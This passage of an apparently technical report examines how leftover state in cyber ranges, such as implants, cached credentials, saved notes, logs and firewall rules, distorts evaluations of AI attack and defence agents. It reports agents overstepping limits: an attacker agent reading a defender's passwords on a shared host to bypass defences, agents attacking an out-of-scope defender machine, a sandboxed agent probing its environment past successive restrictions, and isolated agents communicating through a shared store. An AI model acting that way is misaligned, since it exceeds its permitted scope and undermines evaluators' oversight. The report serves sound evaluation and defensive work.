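Resets add little to the cost of the language models because the agent isn't running during them. The $270,000 estimate is $15 a trial, which matches the highest model cost Singer and colleagues report for a successful attack. A reset mainly takes machine time, plus the time of anyone who has to watch it.

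Reset time matters much more when a program is trained on a range, because training consists of many short runs. Du and Kiekintveld allow three days (4,320 minutes) for training, and the table shows how many eight-minute episodes fit into that time at different reset times. Their resets take 35 to 90 seconds. The longer times in the table show the effect that a slower revert or a rebuild could have.

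| Reset time | Episodes on one copy | Episodes on eight copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 540 | 4,320 |
| 35 seconds | 503 | 4,024 |
| 90 seconds | 454 | 3,632 |
| 4 minutes | 360 | 2,880 |
| 10 minutes | 240 | 1,920 |

A four-minute reset would cut the number of episodes by a third, and a ten-minute rebuild would cut it by more than half. The actual number of episodes is lower in every row because learning from the collected episodes also takes time. Du and Kiekintveld report that after three days, their method had roughly half the losses of two standard learning methods. With a slower reset, all three methods would have had fewer episodes to learn from, which might have changed the comparison.

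With two copies of the range, an agent can attack one while the operator rebuilds the other. If the rebuild takes no longer than a run, the next agent doesn't have to wait. For MHBench, this would remove almost all of the extra 125 days but require up to 50 more machines. An extra copy gives no benefit when the hardware is already full, because the operator could have used the same machines for another run.

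Most evaluators can rebuild the network from code once, shut it down, take snapshots of all the machines, and revert to those snapshots between runs instead of rebuilding each time. OpenStack recommends snapshots before major testing because they provide a restore point without another rebuild. Evaluators need to rebuild when the code changes or the baseline gets too old. In the example, rebuilding every month would keep the backup account's password from expiring.

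## What a run leaves on hosts that are cleaned in place

When an operator reverts or rebuilds every machine from a clean baseline, no change the last agent made to disks or memory reaches the next run. Changes on a host survive when the operator cleans machines in place, resets only some of them, or leaves a disk out of the snapshot, as with the file server's independent disk.

Operators usually reset only some machines to save time. In the example network, the operator might revert only the web server and the file server because the transcript mentions no others. But if the agent ran a script that also logged on to the workstation without printing anything about it, the workstation keeps whatever the script changed.

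In-place cleanup comes from security testing on computers in daily use. Donohue points out in *Invoke-Atomic leaves the nest* that real attackers target employees' workstations and active servers, so security teams want to run their tests there too. A company can't return an employee's computer to an earlier snapshot after each test, so the testing tools try to undo their own changes.

### Cleanup scripts

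MITRE Caldera is an open-source program that runs scripted attacks to test a company's defences. It controls each host through an implant, a small program on the host that contacts Caldera's server for commands. Each scripted action can have a cleanup command that reverses it. In an example from MITRE Caldera's *Basic Usage*, an action creates two text files and its cleanup command deletes them.

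After the attack, Caldera runs the cleanup commands in reverse order. The order matters when one change depends on another. If one action gives an account administrator rights and the next uses those rights to stop a service, the cleanup has to restart the service before it takes the rights away.

Even a listed action can leave something behind. Cleanup commands are optional, and the operator can skip them all. Caldera waits only a set number of seconds for each one before it continues. TTPForge, a similar tool from Facebook Incubator, adds a step's cleanup to its queue only after the step succeeds, so a step that created an account and then failed to give it any rights would leave the account in place.

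Caldera can't clean up a host that it can't reach. ATT&CK Evaluations, a MITRE programme that tests security products with scripted attacks, tells operators to clean up by hand if an implant loses contact before it receives the cleanup commands. In one scenario, this includes deleting the implant's file from the domain controller. Removing an implant from Caldera's list doesn't stop the implant, which reappears in the list the next time it contacts the server.

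Manual cleanup can include checks that it worked. In ATT&CK Evaluations' *Scattered Spider Cleanup Guide*, the operator deletes the attacker's cloud account and then confirms that it no longer appears in the user list. The operator also checks that a cloud machine the attacker created shows as terminated, and cleans the hosts separately.

Atomic Red Team is a collection of small attack tests, which a program called Invoke-Atomic runs. Many of the tests have cleanup commands, according to Donohue, but some may not. In his demonstration, a test copies password data from the Windows registry, the database that holds the system's settings, and the copies stay on the machine until he runs the cleanup. PowerShell Gallery's *Invoke-AtomicTest.ps1* runs cleanup only when the user asks for it. By default, the program also logs its activity to a file in the temporary folder, where a later agent could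 read it.

Some cleanup commands restore the wrong value. One Atomic test in cyberbuff's *T1112* relaxes the rule that decides which scripts PowerShell, a Windows command language, may run. Its cleanup command sets the rule to the Windows default instead of its previous value. If the range's builder had chosen a stricter rule, the next agent would face a less protected machine. Another cleanup command on the same page deletes a setting and ignores errors, so the user sees the same result whether or not the deletion worked.

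All these tools require someone to write the actions in advance. Velociraptor, a monitoring tool that can run the Atomic tests, makes users responsible for understanding what a test does. An evaluator can't review an AI agent's commands in advance, because the agent chooses them during the run. In one trial on an MHBench network, a language model with direct access to a command line ran 108 commands. Singer and colleagues found that 47% to 90% of the tasks performed by this type of system were irrelevant to the attack, such as guessing passwords or attacking services that had no usable weakness. A cleanup script based on the reference attack would not cover these tasks. These systems also used incorrect commands for 6% to 41% of the relevant tasks, and a command that fails can still change the machine.

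The evaluator could write a cleanup script from each transcript, but a transcript shows only the commands and their output. If the agent downloads and runs a program, the transcript may not show which files the program changed. Singer and colleagues' own system would be easier to clean up after, because conventional programs carry out its five types of task and an evaluator could write cleanup commands for each type.

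### Files, accounts and scheduled jobs

Tools, scripts and accounts stay on a host until someone removes them, although some Linux systems empty the folder for temporary files when they boot. Scheduled jobs are also stored on the disk and continue after a reboot.

These leftovers usually make the next run easier. For example, an added account such as `support` gives the next agent another way to log on.

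An implant left running can help the next agent even if that agent never looks for it. Singer and colleagues' system controls hosts with implants based on Caldera's. If a cleanup script missed one on a web server, and the attacker's control server had the same address in the next trial, the implant could contact that server and the agent would start with a host already under its control.

A cleanup script that expects one implant per host may miss some. In one trial with Anthropic's small model Haiku 3.5, the system infected all 15 external web servers twice, so removing one implant from each would have left 15 running.

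Old files and jobs can also interfere with a new run. According to MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques, some malware removes its earlier startup entries and scheduled tasks to prevent errors in a new copy. The Bazar loader, for example, can delete tasks created by a previous instance. An AI agent that installs the same tool as the last agent may run into such errors without recognizing the cause. Caldera doesn't download a file that already exists on the host, so if an earlier run left a damaged copy, the next run may use it.

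Defending agents also leave residue. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, one defender set up monitoring scripts that ran every three and five minutes. If similar scripts also blocked suspicious addresses and the operator left them in place, they would keep defending the network in a later run meant to have no defender.

A cleanup script also has to keep the files that the builder planted. Both professional ranges in the same study simulate already compromised networks, so their baselines contain malware. Two defenders removed some of it. An operator who cleaned these ranges in place would have to restore what the defenders removed, and a script that deleted every suspicious file would remove even more of the planted malware.

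### Cached credentials

Windows keeps the credentials of logged-on users in memory so users don't have to enter a password for every server. It normally removes the credentials when the user signs out. Closing a remote desktop window only disconnects the session, which stays open until someone signs it out, the machine reboots or a time limit ends it. An agent with full control of the machine can often act with the rights of anyone who has an open session there.

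Windows can usually renew Kerberos tickets for up to seven days, and changing a user's password doesn't cancel their existing tickets. Domain controllers protect logon tickets with a secret key and accept both the current key and the previous one. To invalidate all old logon tickets, an operator therefore has to change the key twice, as one defender did in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. Simulated users then have to log on again before the next run.

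A reboot clears sessions and tickets from a Windows machine's memory, but some credentials remain on disk. By default, Windows saves a value calculated from the password of each of the last ten domain users to log on, so that they can log on again when no domain controller is available. An agent can't log on with this value but can use it to test guesses at the password.

SSH keys are files that let a user log in to a server without a password, and they normally do not expire. An agent may leave a copy of a stolen key on another host or add its own key to the list a server accepts. Either change survives a password reset and a reboot.

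Linux shells usually save a history of the commands a user types, which can include passwords. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* attributes the compromise of three hosts to credentials that agents found in files such as command histories, configuration files and logs. If one agent types a stolen password into a command, the next agent may find it in the history.

Deleting saved credentials can make a range harder than its baseline. By default, Caldera clears the command history when it takes control of a host. If the range's builder hid a password in a web server's command history as a clue, later agents won't find it there. Deleting every SSH key would cause a similar problem in a small MHBench network modelled on the Equifax breach, where keys on the web servers give access to the databases.

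### Changed logs

Logs are stored on disk and survive a reboot, but most systems limit their size or age. By default, Windows limits its security log to 20 megabytes and overwrites the oldest entries when the log is full. In one session in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, an agent made 6,192 attempts to guess passwords. If each attempt added one kilobyte to a full log of that size, the new entries would overwrite about 30% of it, which could erase clues that the builder had planted in the oldest entries.

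Logs can also contain passwords. In the same session, the defender changed the administrators' passwords, but the attacker found one of the new passwords in a record of the defender's commands. That record was on a central log server, which isn't cleaned if the operator resets only the other hosts, but individual machines can keep similar records.

Old alerts matter most in a range with a defender. The defenders on the professional ranges started 30 minutes before the attacker, and one used this time to search old logs and found signs that someone had used PsExec in November 2023. PsExec is a tool for running programs on other Windows machines. The defender's later detection rules covered PsExec and other Windows tools, but the attacker used only Linux tools. The old entry may have influenced the defender's choice of rules, though it might have chosen the same ones anyway.

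Alerts from an earlier run could mislead a defender or give it an unfair advantage. If every attacking agent works from the same address, the defender can find that address in old alerts and block it before the attack starts. If the previous agent deleted the logs, the defender has no record of normal activity to compare with the new attack.

A disk can also fill up over several runs. If the web server has 6 gigabytes free and each run adds 1.5 gigabytes of logs and scan results, the disk is full after four runs. In the fifth, the server may be unable to accept uploads or write to its database.

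### Broken services

A crashed service stays down until something restarts it. Some services restart automatically, and a reboot brings back most of the others if their files are intact. In one *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* session, workstations crashed during the attack and the agent took full control of only 6 of 13 hosts, compared with 11 in another session on the same range. The paper says the crashes prevented full compromise, but doesn't show that they account for the whole difference. If the workstations had stayed down after a reset, the next agent would have started with fewer hosts to attack.

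A reboot doesn't undo changes to stored data. If the agent deletes the target document or changes a table in the web server's database, a cleanup script can restore it only from a saved copy.

Password guessing can lock accounts. The lock is stored in the domain's database, so restarting the workstation doesn't remove it. Suppose the domain locks an account for 30 minutes after ten wrong passwords, and the agent locks the backup account two minutes before its run ends. If cleanup takes ten minutes, the correct password will fail for the first 18 minutes of the next run.

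Changed passwords last until someone changes them back. As with the backup account, they can help or hinder the next agent, depending on whether it also finds the new password. A changed machine account password can also cut the workstation off from the domain.

Some residue stops the cleanup script from reaching the host. On an MHBench network, a defender blocked all traffic to a web server before allowing its own connection, and locked itself out. The block also cut the attacker off from the web server and a connected employee machine. The attacker captured 18 of 30 flags, the strings that mark its targets, compared with 20 without a defender. If the block had stayed in place, a cleanup script working over the network couldn't have removed it, and the operator would have needed the hypervisor's console or a reboot.

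A reboot clears Linux firewall rules only if no one has saved them to disk. In another session, a defender turned off password logins on its own machine without first installing a key. That setting is stored in a file, so a reboot wouldn't have restored the defender's access.

### An administrator's session left on the workstation

Suppose the evaluator makes the example task harder by letting only a domain administrator read the document. The backup account can now manage the workstation but can't read the document. An encrypted archive on the workstation contains the administrator's password, and the agent has to use clues on two servers to work out how to open it. At the baseline, nobody is logged on to the workstation.

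The first agent takes control of the workstation but runs out of time before it can open the archive. The operator then cleans the machines in place. For another scenario, ATT&CK Evaluations describes a cleanup procedure in which the operator opens a remote desktop session as a domain administrator, runs the cleanup scripts, and then signs out as a separate step. In the example, the operator connects to the workstation the same way and runs the scripts, but closes the window without signing out. The scripts have removed the agent's files, but the administrator's session is still open.

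| Step | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Break into the web server | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Find the backup account's password | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Take control of the workstation | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Open the archive | Fails | Skipped |
| Fetch the document | Not reached | Succeeds with the rights of the open session |

The second agent needed less skill than the task was meant to require, but an evaluator who checks only whether it fetched the document will record a full success. If the two runs tested different models, the second model would appear more capable, although both solved the same three steps. The effect on the success rate depends on how often agents reach the workstation.

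The operator's cleanup created this advantage, since the first agent never had the administrator's password. So every run after the first cleanup could benefit until someone signs out or restarts the workstation.

A reboot would end the session, but the value Windows calculated from the administrator's password could still be on the disk. Reverting the workstation would remove both, but if it is the only machine reverted, its machine account password may no longer match the one on the domain controllers. An operator who has to clean in place can use a local account with a different password on each machine. A forgotten session would then give the next agent no rights beyond the workstation it already controls.

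### What removes each kind of residue

A reboot starts any program that the agent set to run at startup, and it ends sessions that the baseline needs, such as a simulated user's logon. Clearing the logs removes any baseline entries along with the old alerts.

In the table, "revert" means returning the affected host to a clean baseline that includes all its disks. For domain accounts, it means reverting every domain controller.

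| Residue | Usual effect on the next run | Does a reboot remove it? | Does a cleanup script remove it? | Does a revert remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and scripts | Easier; old copies can cause errors | No, except in some temporary folders | Only those it lists | Yes |
| Added accounts | Easier | No | Only those it lists | Yes; domain accounts need all controllers |
| Scheduled jobs | Easier or harder | No | Only those it lists | Yes |
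| Open logon sessions | Easier | Yes | If it signs the users out | Yes |
| Kerberos tickets in memory | Easier until they expire | Yes | If it clears them | Yes, but not copies on other machines |
| Saved keys and command history | Easier | No | If it separates them from planted clues | Yes |
| Deleted clues | Harder | No | Only if it has a copy | Yes |
| Old alerts | Can help or mislead a defender | No | If it deletes the right entries | Yes |
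| Full disk | Harder | Rarely | If it deletes enough files | Yes |
| Crashed service | Harder | Usually | If it restarts the service | Yes |
| Altered data | Easier or harder | No | Only if it has a copy | Yes |
| Locked domain account | Harder until the lock ends | No | If it unlocks the account | Yes, with all controllers |
| Changed password | Easier or harder | No | If it sets the old password again | Yes, on every machine that stores it |
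| Firewall rule on a host | Harder | Only if nobody saved the rule | If it can still reach the host | Yes |

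## State kept outside the machines being reset

An operator can revert every target perfectly and still give the next agent a different test. Let *G* be the state of the machines the operator resets, and *O* everything else that can affect a run. The first run starts from *G*₀ and *O*₀ and ends with *G*₁ and *O*₁. The revert restores *G*₀ but leaves *O*₁ unchanged, so the second run starts from *G*₀ and *O*₁.

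After a reset, the restored machines and the state kept outside them may form a combination that never existed before. In the example network, the firewall still blocks the attacker machine because of a scan, but the web server's restored log has no record of that scan. A good revert can even make outside state more useful to the next agent, because it restores the passwords and weaknesses that the last agent discovered.

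### The attacker machine and its control server

Some operators leave the attacker machine out of the reset because it isn't a target. But many attack programs save their results on it. John the Ripper and hashcat, which recover passwords by testing guesses, keep a file of every password they have found. If the first agent spends 40 minutes of a 75-minute run recovering the password of an encrypted archive, and the file survives the reset, the second agent can get the password from it at once.

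Many attacks also use a control server for the implants on captured hosts. It usually stores a list of those hosts, any passwords the attacker has collected, and commands that the implants haven't picked up yet. Reverting the targets removes the implants but not these records. The next agent can read the names and addresses of hosts it hasn't reached, or waste time sending commands to implants that no longer exist. If the control server identifies implants by host name, a new implant may receive a command left over from the previous run's implant on the same host.

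Reverting the attacker machine clears these records only if the control server runs on it. Evaluators who use one control server for several ranges have to clear its database separately.

### The agent's saved notes

A language model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. In sessions of more than eight hours, agents in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* approached this limit, and the software running them replaced earlier messages with summaries. The summaries left out passwords and scan results, so the agents scanned hosts again and repeated attacks they had already completed. The researchers therefore had the agents save their findings about each host in a separate file named after its network address. This reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

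These files help an agent during a long run, but they can also help the next agent if they survive the reset. Reverted hosts have the same addresses and passwords, so the next agent can easily match each file to its host and use the passwords in it. If the operator rebuilds the range with new passwords, the old files become misleading.

The agent's software may store notes on the attacker machine, in its own database, or with an online service. Reverting the attacker machine removes only the notes stored there. The evaluator also has to make sure the software starts a new conversation for each run, because if it resumes the old one, the agent has its whole history even without notes.

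A defender in training has to remember some of what happened in earlier episodes, and Du and Kiekintveld's program learns from stored episodes. Another part of the program estimates the attacker's type from the last ten observations and actions, which cover 50 seconds. If the software doesn't clear this record between episodes, the defender begins the next episode by reacting to the previous attacker.

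### Central log and alert servers

Logs copied to a central server remain after the operator reverts the hosts. In two *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* sessions, the attacker found a domain administrator's password in such copies, once in an alert database that didn't require a login. If such a password is part of the baseline, it works in every later run. If the defender set it during the run, reverting the domain controllers invalidates it, and the next agent may waste time trying it.

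Monitoring tools can also change the hosts they monitor. The attackers in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* used the monitoring systems to attack the network in three of four experiments, including by running commands on hosts through Velociraptor. If a tool like this queues jobs for offline machines, it can run the previous attacker's command on the clean machines as soon as they reconnect. The operator would then see a successful revert followed by a new compromise, before the next agent has done anything.

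Alert rules that count events over a time window can combine events from two runs. Suppose a rule raises an alarm after 20 failed logons in ten minutes. If the first agent causes 15 failures just before its run ends and the reset takes 90 seconds, the second agent can set off the alarm with only five failures. Slow processing can also cause alerts to be counted in the wrong run. Du and Kiekintveld's defender receives a count of each host's new alerts every five seconds, so a backlog from one episode could appear in the first few counts of the next.

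Keeping the range permanently at its baseline date gives every run the same timestamps, so a search of the central log server for events between 10:00 and 11:15 returns records from all runs. A defending agent may mistake an old attack for a current one, and an evaluator may attribute one agent's actions to another.

### Package and name-lookup caches

A package cache keeps copies of software that machines have downloaded, so that later downloads are faster. These copies usually make little difference to an attack, but they matter more if the range can reach the internet only through the cache, because a tool that one agent downloaded may then be available to every later agent.

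Some package servers also accept uploads, so an agent could leave notes there or replace a program with an altered version. Rebuilding the range doesn't protect against the altered program if the new machines install it from the same server.

Name servers also cache recent answers for a set time. Suppose a name server outside the range caches the file server's address for 60 minutes, just before a ten-minute rebuild that changes the address. For the first 50 minutes of the next run, machines that rely on this name server may look for the file server at the old address. Name servers can also cache the answer that a name doesn't exist, so a lookup during the rebuild can cause failures afterwards. The operator can clear the cache before starting the agent, or keep the addresses fixed.

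### Platform firewall rules in FOE-Dreamer

Du and Kiekintveld train a program, FOE-Dreamer, to defend eight Linux machines. It can isolate a host, reboot it, increase its logging, plant a decoy or wait. It isolates a host by changing the host's OpenStack security group, a named set of firewall rules that the cloud platform applies to the machine's network connection. OpenStack keeps this setting in its own database, so reverting the guest disks removes the decoys and the logging changes but doesn't end an isolation. A host isolated in one episode can therefore still be isolated when the next one starts.

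The network has two public web servers with the same vulnerability, and the attacker can enter through either. Suppose the defender isolates the first web server after an intrusion, and the operator then reverts only the disks.

| Part of the range | End of the first episode | Start of the second episode |
|---|---|---|
| First web server's disk | Contains the attacker's changes | Clean |
| First web server's security group | Isolated | Isolated |
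| Attacker's possible entry points | Second web server | Second web server |
| Simulated users' visits to the first web server | Fail and cause alerts | Fail and cause alerts |
| Defender's actions in this episode | One isolation | None |

The second attacker has one entry point instead of two. If the defender isolates the other web server as well, the third attacker can't enter the network, so even a defender that does nothing would have no intrusions. In Du and Kiekintveld's tests, a defender that never acted lost an average of 178 points against a cautious attacker and 285 against a bolder one, the worst results of any method they tried.

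The leftover isolation helps the defender, but it can also hurt its score, because the defender loses points when users can't reach a host. In the second episode, users' visits fail even though the defender hasn't isolated anything. A learning program may therefore learn that such failures happen regardless of its actions, and underestimate how many points it loses by isolating a host.

This leakage could increase during training. Isolating a host takes less than a second, while rebooting it takes two to six seconds, and Du and Kiekintveld report that their defender learned to prefer isolation when the two actions were otherwise equally good. A better-trained defender might therefore leave more hosts isolated, and some of its apparent improvement would come from the damaged range.

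Whether a host stays isolated after a reset depends on how the operator restores the machines. OpenStack can replace a machine's disk while keeping its network port, so the port stays in the same security group. If a script deletes the machine and creates another with a new port, the new port gets the group named in the script. Du and Kiekintveld don't mention security groups when they describe their reset. Their software probably resets the groups too, because otherwise isolated hosts would accumulate over hundreds of episodes until no attacker could enter.

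To fix this, the operator can save each host's original group and restore it during the reset. This takes under a second per host and adds less than eight seconds to each reset. The operator should lift an isolation only after reverting all the machines.

### Other firewalls and cloud accounts

Some operators treat a range's firewalls as fixed equipment and don't reset them, even when they are virtual machines. In a *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* scenario with two organizations, the defender added 17 rules to the two outer firewalls and later blocked the attacker's address on both firewalls and on three mail servers. The attacker spent about six more hours trying to get around the block and never captured a host. If the operator reverted only the mail servers, the firewalls would block the next attacker at that address from the start, even in a run without a defender. The defender hadn't saved its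 firewall rules to disk, so rebooting the firewalls would have removed them.

A range that includes cloud services also has state in the provider's account system. An agent may create users, access keys or storage there, and an access key can work from any computer until someone cancels it. Leftover machines and disks count towards the account's limits, so if one run uses up the remaining storage allowance, the operator may be unable to build the range for the next run.

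On a commercial range, the evaluator may have no access to these layers. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* also tested agents on Hack The Box's PRO Labs, where the researchers couldn't inspect the hosts or collect system logs. An evaluator in that position has to rely on the provider's reset.

### Shared management hosts

A management host is a computer that evaluators use to start and supervise runs. It may hold instructions, transcripts and passwords for several agents, and reverting the range doesn't remove this data.

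In an early *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* experiment, the attacking and defending agents shared such a host. The attacker searched its files and found the defender's instructions, which included administrator passwords for the monitoring systems and every machine the defender managed. It used these passwords to bypass the defences completely. The researchers then gave each agent its own machine with a separate file system. They report the bypass as a single incident and give no estimate of how often it would happen.

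The two agents ran at the same time, but the file could also help a later attacker. If it stayed on the management host after the operator reverted the range, every password in it that matched the baseline would work again.

Separate file systems don't prevent attacks over the network. Some of the researchers' attacking agents turned to the defender's machine when they couldn't reach their intended targets, and the researchers had to add an instruction that it was out of scope. This works only if the agent complies. Du and Kiekintveld instead put their defender and its control software on a separate subnet that attackers can't reach from any machine they control.

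A sandboxed agent can also learn about earlier work from shared services. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes running OpenClaw, an open-source coding agent, in a sandbox (an isolated environment for testing software) and asking it to find out how and why it had been deployed. At first, the agent's only network access was to language models, through AISI's internal proxies.

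A single request returned the names of more than a thousand fine-tuned models, and the agent used them to reconstruct an accurate timeline of some of AISI's research. It also identified AISI from domain names and security certificates, and worked out an employee's full name from a username in the sandbox's name-lookup settings. AISI tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent kept finding other ways to get the same information.

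Replacing the sandbox wouldn't have removed the model names, because the agent got them from an outside service. However, AISI had asked the agent to investigate its environment, and the timeline contained research themes rather than solutions to a task. The experiment therefore doesn't show that agents in ordinary runs look for such records or score higher because of them.

AISI was also concerned that an agent might behave differently if it recognized that it was being evaluated. Removing every identifying detail may not prevent this, because an unusually empty environment can itself suggest a test.

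### Channels between concurrent runs

A reset between runs can't separate agents working at the same time. If two agents can write to the same folder, database or package server, one can leave a password there and the other can use it minutes later. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared store. Such runs fail Casheekar and Tangirala's condition of cross-unit separation even if each starts on new machines.

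Runs can also affect each other without exchanging information. Du and Kiekintveld run eight copies of the network under one account on the same OpenStack cluster. They report a high background load during training, and reboot time depends on the load. A defender in one copy may therefore wait longer for its action to take effect when another copy is busy. An evaluator can reduce this delay by reserving processor time and memory for each copy, but fewer copies will then fit on the same hardware.

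### Remedies and their costs

The simplest protection against leftover notes and tool files is a new attacker machine for every run. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the attacker and defender machines on the professional ranges each had two virtual processors, 8 gigabytes of memory and a 41-gigabyte disk. Ten concurrent runs, each with an attacker and a defender, would need 40 virtual processors, 160 gigabytes of memory and, with full clones, 820 gigabytes of disk. The evaluator also has to copy the agent's files before deleting the attacker machine, or lose evidence of how the attack worked.

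Each run should also have its own credentials for the attacker machine, monitoring systems, cloud platform and model service. The evaluation software can create them before the run and revoke them afterwards. They have to last for the whole run. One *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* session took more than 12 hours, so a credential that expired after eight would have stopped the agent partway through.

Changing the passwords planted in the range makes old notes useless, but it can also change the difficulty. Suppose an agent tests ten passwords a second from a list of common passwords. It reaches the 1,000th password after 100 seconds, but the 900,000th only after 25 hours. The evaluator can avoid this by changing only the passwords that the agent is supposed to find in files and keeping those it has to guess. The evaluator then also has to update the reference attack with the new passwords.

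Giving each run separate storage prevents an agent from reading notes and transcripts from earlier runs, provided that its credentials work only for its own folder or database. This mainly adds administrative work, since the 200 runs for one system on MHBench need 200 sets of storage and credentials. Software has to create and remove them, because a person would probably make mistakes.

Package caches also need to be isolated between runs. The evaluator can give each run its own cache, which takes more storage and repeats downloads, or let all runs read from one cache that no agent can change. Someone has to fill the shared cache with every necessary package in advance.

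Names that include a label for the copy, like the host names in Du and Kiekintveld's copies, keep software from confusing one copy with another. They also keep each copy's logs separate and give each copy its own connection point on the control server. Scripts then have to take the label as a setting instead of using fixed names. Consecutive runs on the same copy have the same label, so their records also need a run number.

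Names don't restrict access by themselves, and AISI's experiment shows that descriptive names can reveal what researchers are working on. Random labels avoid this if the evaluator keeps the list of their meanings where agents can't read it, but people then have to consult the list whenever something goes wrong.

To reset a central log server, the operator should end the run, wait for the last records to arrive, export the logs, check the exported copy, and then empty the server. Emptying it too early can destroy the only record of the attack. At 100 megabytes a second, exporting 20 gigabytes takes 200 seconds, more than twice as long as Du and Kiekintveld's slowest reset. The operator also has to put back any baseline entries, such as planted clues or old alerts. If each range has its own log server, the operator can export the new records and revert the server with the other machines, which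 restores the baseline entries automatically. This requires an additional virtual machine for each copy of the range.

No reset can undo what an agent does on the live internet. After its July 2026 incident, AISI needed GitHub's help to remove what an agent had left there. Blocking internet access prevents such effects, but the builder then has to provide every tool the agent may need. Blocking access also stops agents from looking up solutions. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* reports that an agent captured 19 of 27 flags in one PRO Labs run, but that only 14 could be verified as legitimate because the agent had found published solutions online.

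## How leftover state changes measured success rates

Leftover state can raise or lower the measured success rate. It can also make runs depend on one another, so that ten runs provide less information than ten independent runs would.

### Two invented cases

The following two cases are invented. An agent attacks the example network ten times, and it has a 20% chance of fetching the document in a run that starts from the baseline. With a perfect reset before each run, it would succeed twice on average.

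In the first case, the reset misses the attacker machine. The first agent to succeed leaves its notes there, and every later run has a 60% chance of success. Let *p* be the success rate from the baseline, *q* the rate with the notes and *n* the number of runs. Run number *i* starts without notes only if all the earlier runs failed, which has probability (1 − *p*)ⁱ⁻¹. Adding these probabilities gives *c*, the expected number of runs without notes:

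*c* = 1 + (1 − *p*) + … + (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = [1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ] / *p*

For ten runs at 20%, *c* is 4.46, so the other 5.54 runs have the notes. The expected number of successes is

*pc* + *q*(*n* − *c*) = 0.2 × 4.46 + 0.6 × 5.54 ≈ 4.2

In the second case, each run has a 15% chance of breaking a service that the attack needs, and the reset never repairs it. Let *b* be that chance. The service still works at the start of run *i* with probability (1 − *b*)ⁱ⁻¹, and the same kind of sum gives the expected number of successes:

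*p*[1 − (1 − *b*)ⁿ] / *b* = 0.2 × 5.35 ≈ 1.1

This formula assumes that the damage affects only later runs and is equally likely after a success and after a failure. If it also spoils the run that causes it, the expected number falls to 0.9.

| Run | No residue | Notes survive | Service may break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 28% | 17% |
| 5 | 20% | 44% | 10% |
| 10 | 20% | 55% | 5% |
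| Expected successes in ten runs | 2.0 | 4.2 | 1.1 |

An evaluator who sees only the total could easily miss either fault. A range with no leftover state would still produce four or more successes in 12% of such experiments, and one or none in 38%.

The error grows with more runs. Over 100 runs, the expected success rate is 58% in the first case and 1.3% in the second. The evaluator would also report a narrower margin of error, because the usual formula assumes the runs are independent.

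### When model B always runs after model A

Leftover state distorts comparisons between models most, because one model's runs may all come before the other's. Suppose models A and B both have a true success rate of 20%, and the evaluator runs A ten times and then B ten times on the same range. State left over from A's runs can raise or lower B's measured success rate, so the models can appear to differ even though their true rates are the same.

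| Residue | A's expected successes | B's expected successes | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.0 | No difference |
| Notes survive | 4.2 | 5.8 | B is better |
| Service may break | 1.1 | 0.2 | A is better |

Evaluators usually test older models first, so leftover state that helps later runs can look like progress from one generation of models to the next. Repeating the whole experiment in the same order would reproduce this false difference.

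If the operator rebuilds the range before B's first run but not between runs, the two equal models again get equal scores. The measured gap between unequal models may still be wrong. If notes raise the success rate of later runs to 60%, a model with a true rate of 10% would average 2.7 successes in ten runs and a model with a true rate of 20% would average 4.2, so the expected gap grows from 1.0 to 1.5 successes.

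That calculation assumes that both models benefit equally from the notes, which may not be true. In an analogous coding experiment by Li and colleagues, GLM-5.3-Flash beat Qwen-3.8-Flash by 17.8 percentage points on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, when both started clean. When they inherited another agent's failed work, Qwen-3.8-Flash won by 15.2 points. The researchers had selected that work, so the size of the reversal can't be generalized to ordinary leftover state. Still, the reversal means that an evaluator can't correct for leftover state by subtracting the same number of points from every model's score.

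In a range with a defender, a fault on one side can also make the other side look skilled. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* describes an experiment in which an automated attacker, Lore, performed poorly. The researchers thought the defending programs were blocking it until they added a defender that did nothing, which scored very well because Lore was doing nothing either. They then began each day with a calibration round in which Lore ran without a defender. A service left broken by an earlier run could mislead an evaluator in the same way, though the paper doesn't attribute Lore's fault to leftover state.

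### Metrics that combine several trials

Some metrics combine the results of several trials, and leakage affects each of them differently. Besides Success (a critical asset captured in any of the five trials) and Reliability (the number of successful trials), Singer and colleagues report TotalAcquisition for MHBench. It counts the different assets captured across all five trials and divides by the number of assets in the environment:

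TotalAcquisition = |*G*₁ ∪ *G*₂ ∪ … ∪ *G*₅| / |*C*|

Here *G*₁ is the set of assets captured in the first trial, and *C* is the set of all critical assets.

Any state that carries over between trials can affect this metric. One of MHBench's chain environments has 25 hosts with critical data, and each host holds credentials for another. Suppose a hypothetical system has time to capture five hosts per trial and always takes the same route. With a full reset before each trial, it captures the same five hosts and scores 20%. If its access survives, each trial starts where the last one stopped, so after five trials it has captured all 25 hosts and scores 100%.

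TotalAcquisition can rise even on a clean range, so a rise doesn't prove leakage. If a system has an independent 20% chance of capturing each asset in each trial, it will capture 67% of the assets at least once in five trials. The evaluator should also report the share captured in each trial, which has no reason to grow with the trial number on a clean range. In the invented chain, this share stays at 20% only because each trial captures new hosts. A list of the assets captured in each trial would reveal this pattern. Singer and colleagues logged the tasks and attack states of every trial, so they could check for it.

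In the invented case where notes survive, Success doesn't change, because the notes appear only after the first success. The chance of at least one success in five trials stays at 67%, but expected Reliability rises from 1.0 to 1.7 successful trials out of five. In the invented case where a service may break, both metrics fall, and the chance of at least one success drops to 53%.

The effect is largest for metrics that require every trial to succeed. Casheekar and Tangirala discuss one from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents use tools and talk to simulated users. The metric estimates the probability that *k* independent trials all succeed, but if one trial affects the next, the formula no longer estimates that probability. At a true success rate of 20%, the chance of five successes in a row is 0.03%. If notes left by the first success raised the rate to 60% for the other four trials, the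 chance would be 2.6%, or 81 times as high.

### Effective sample size

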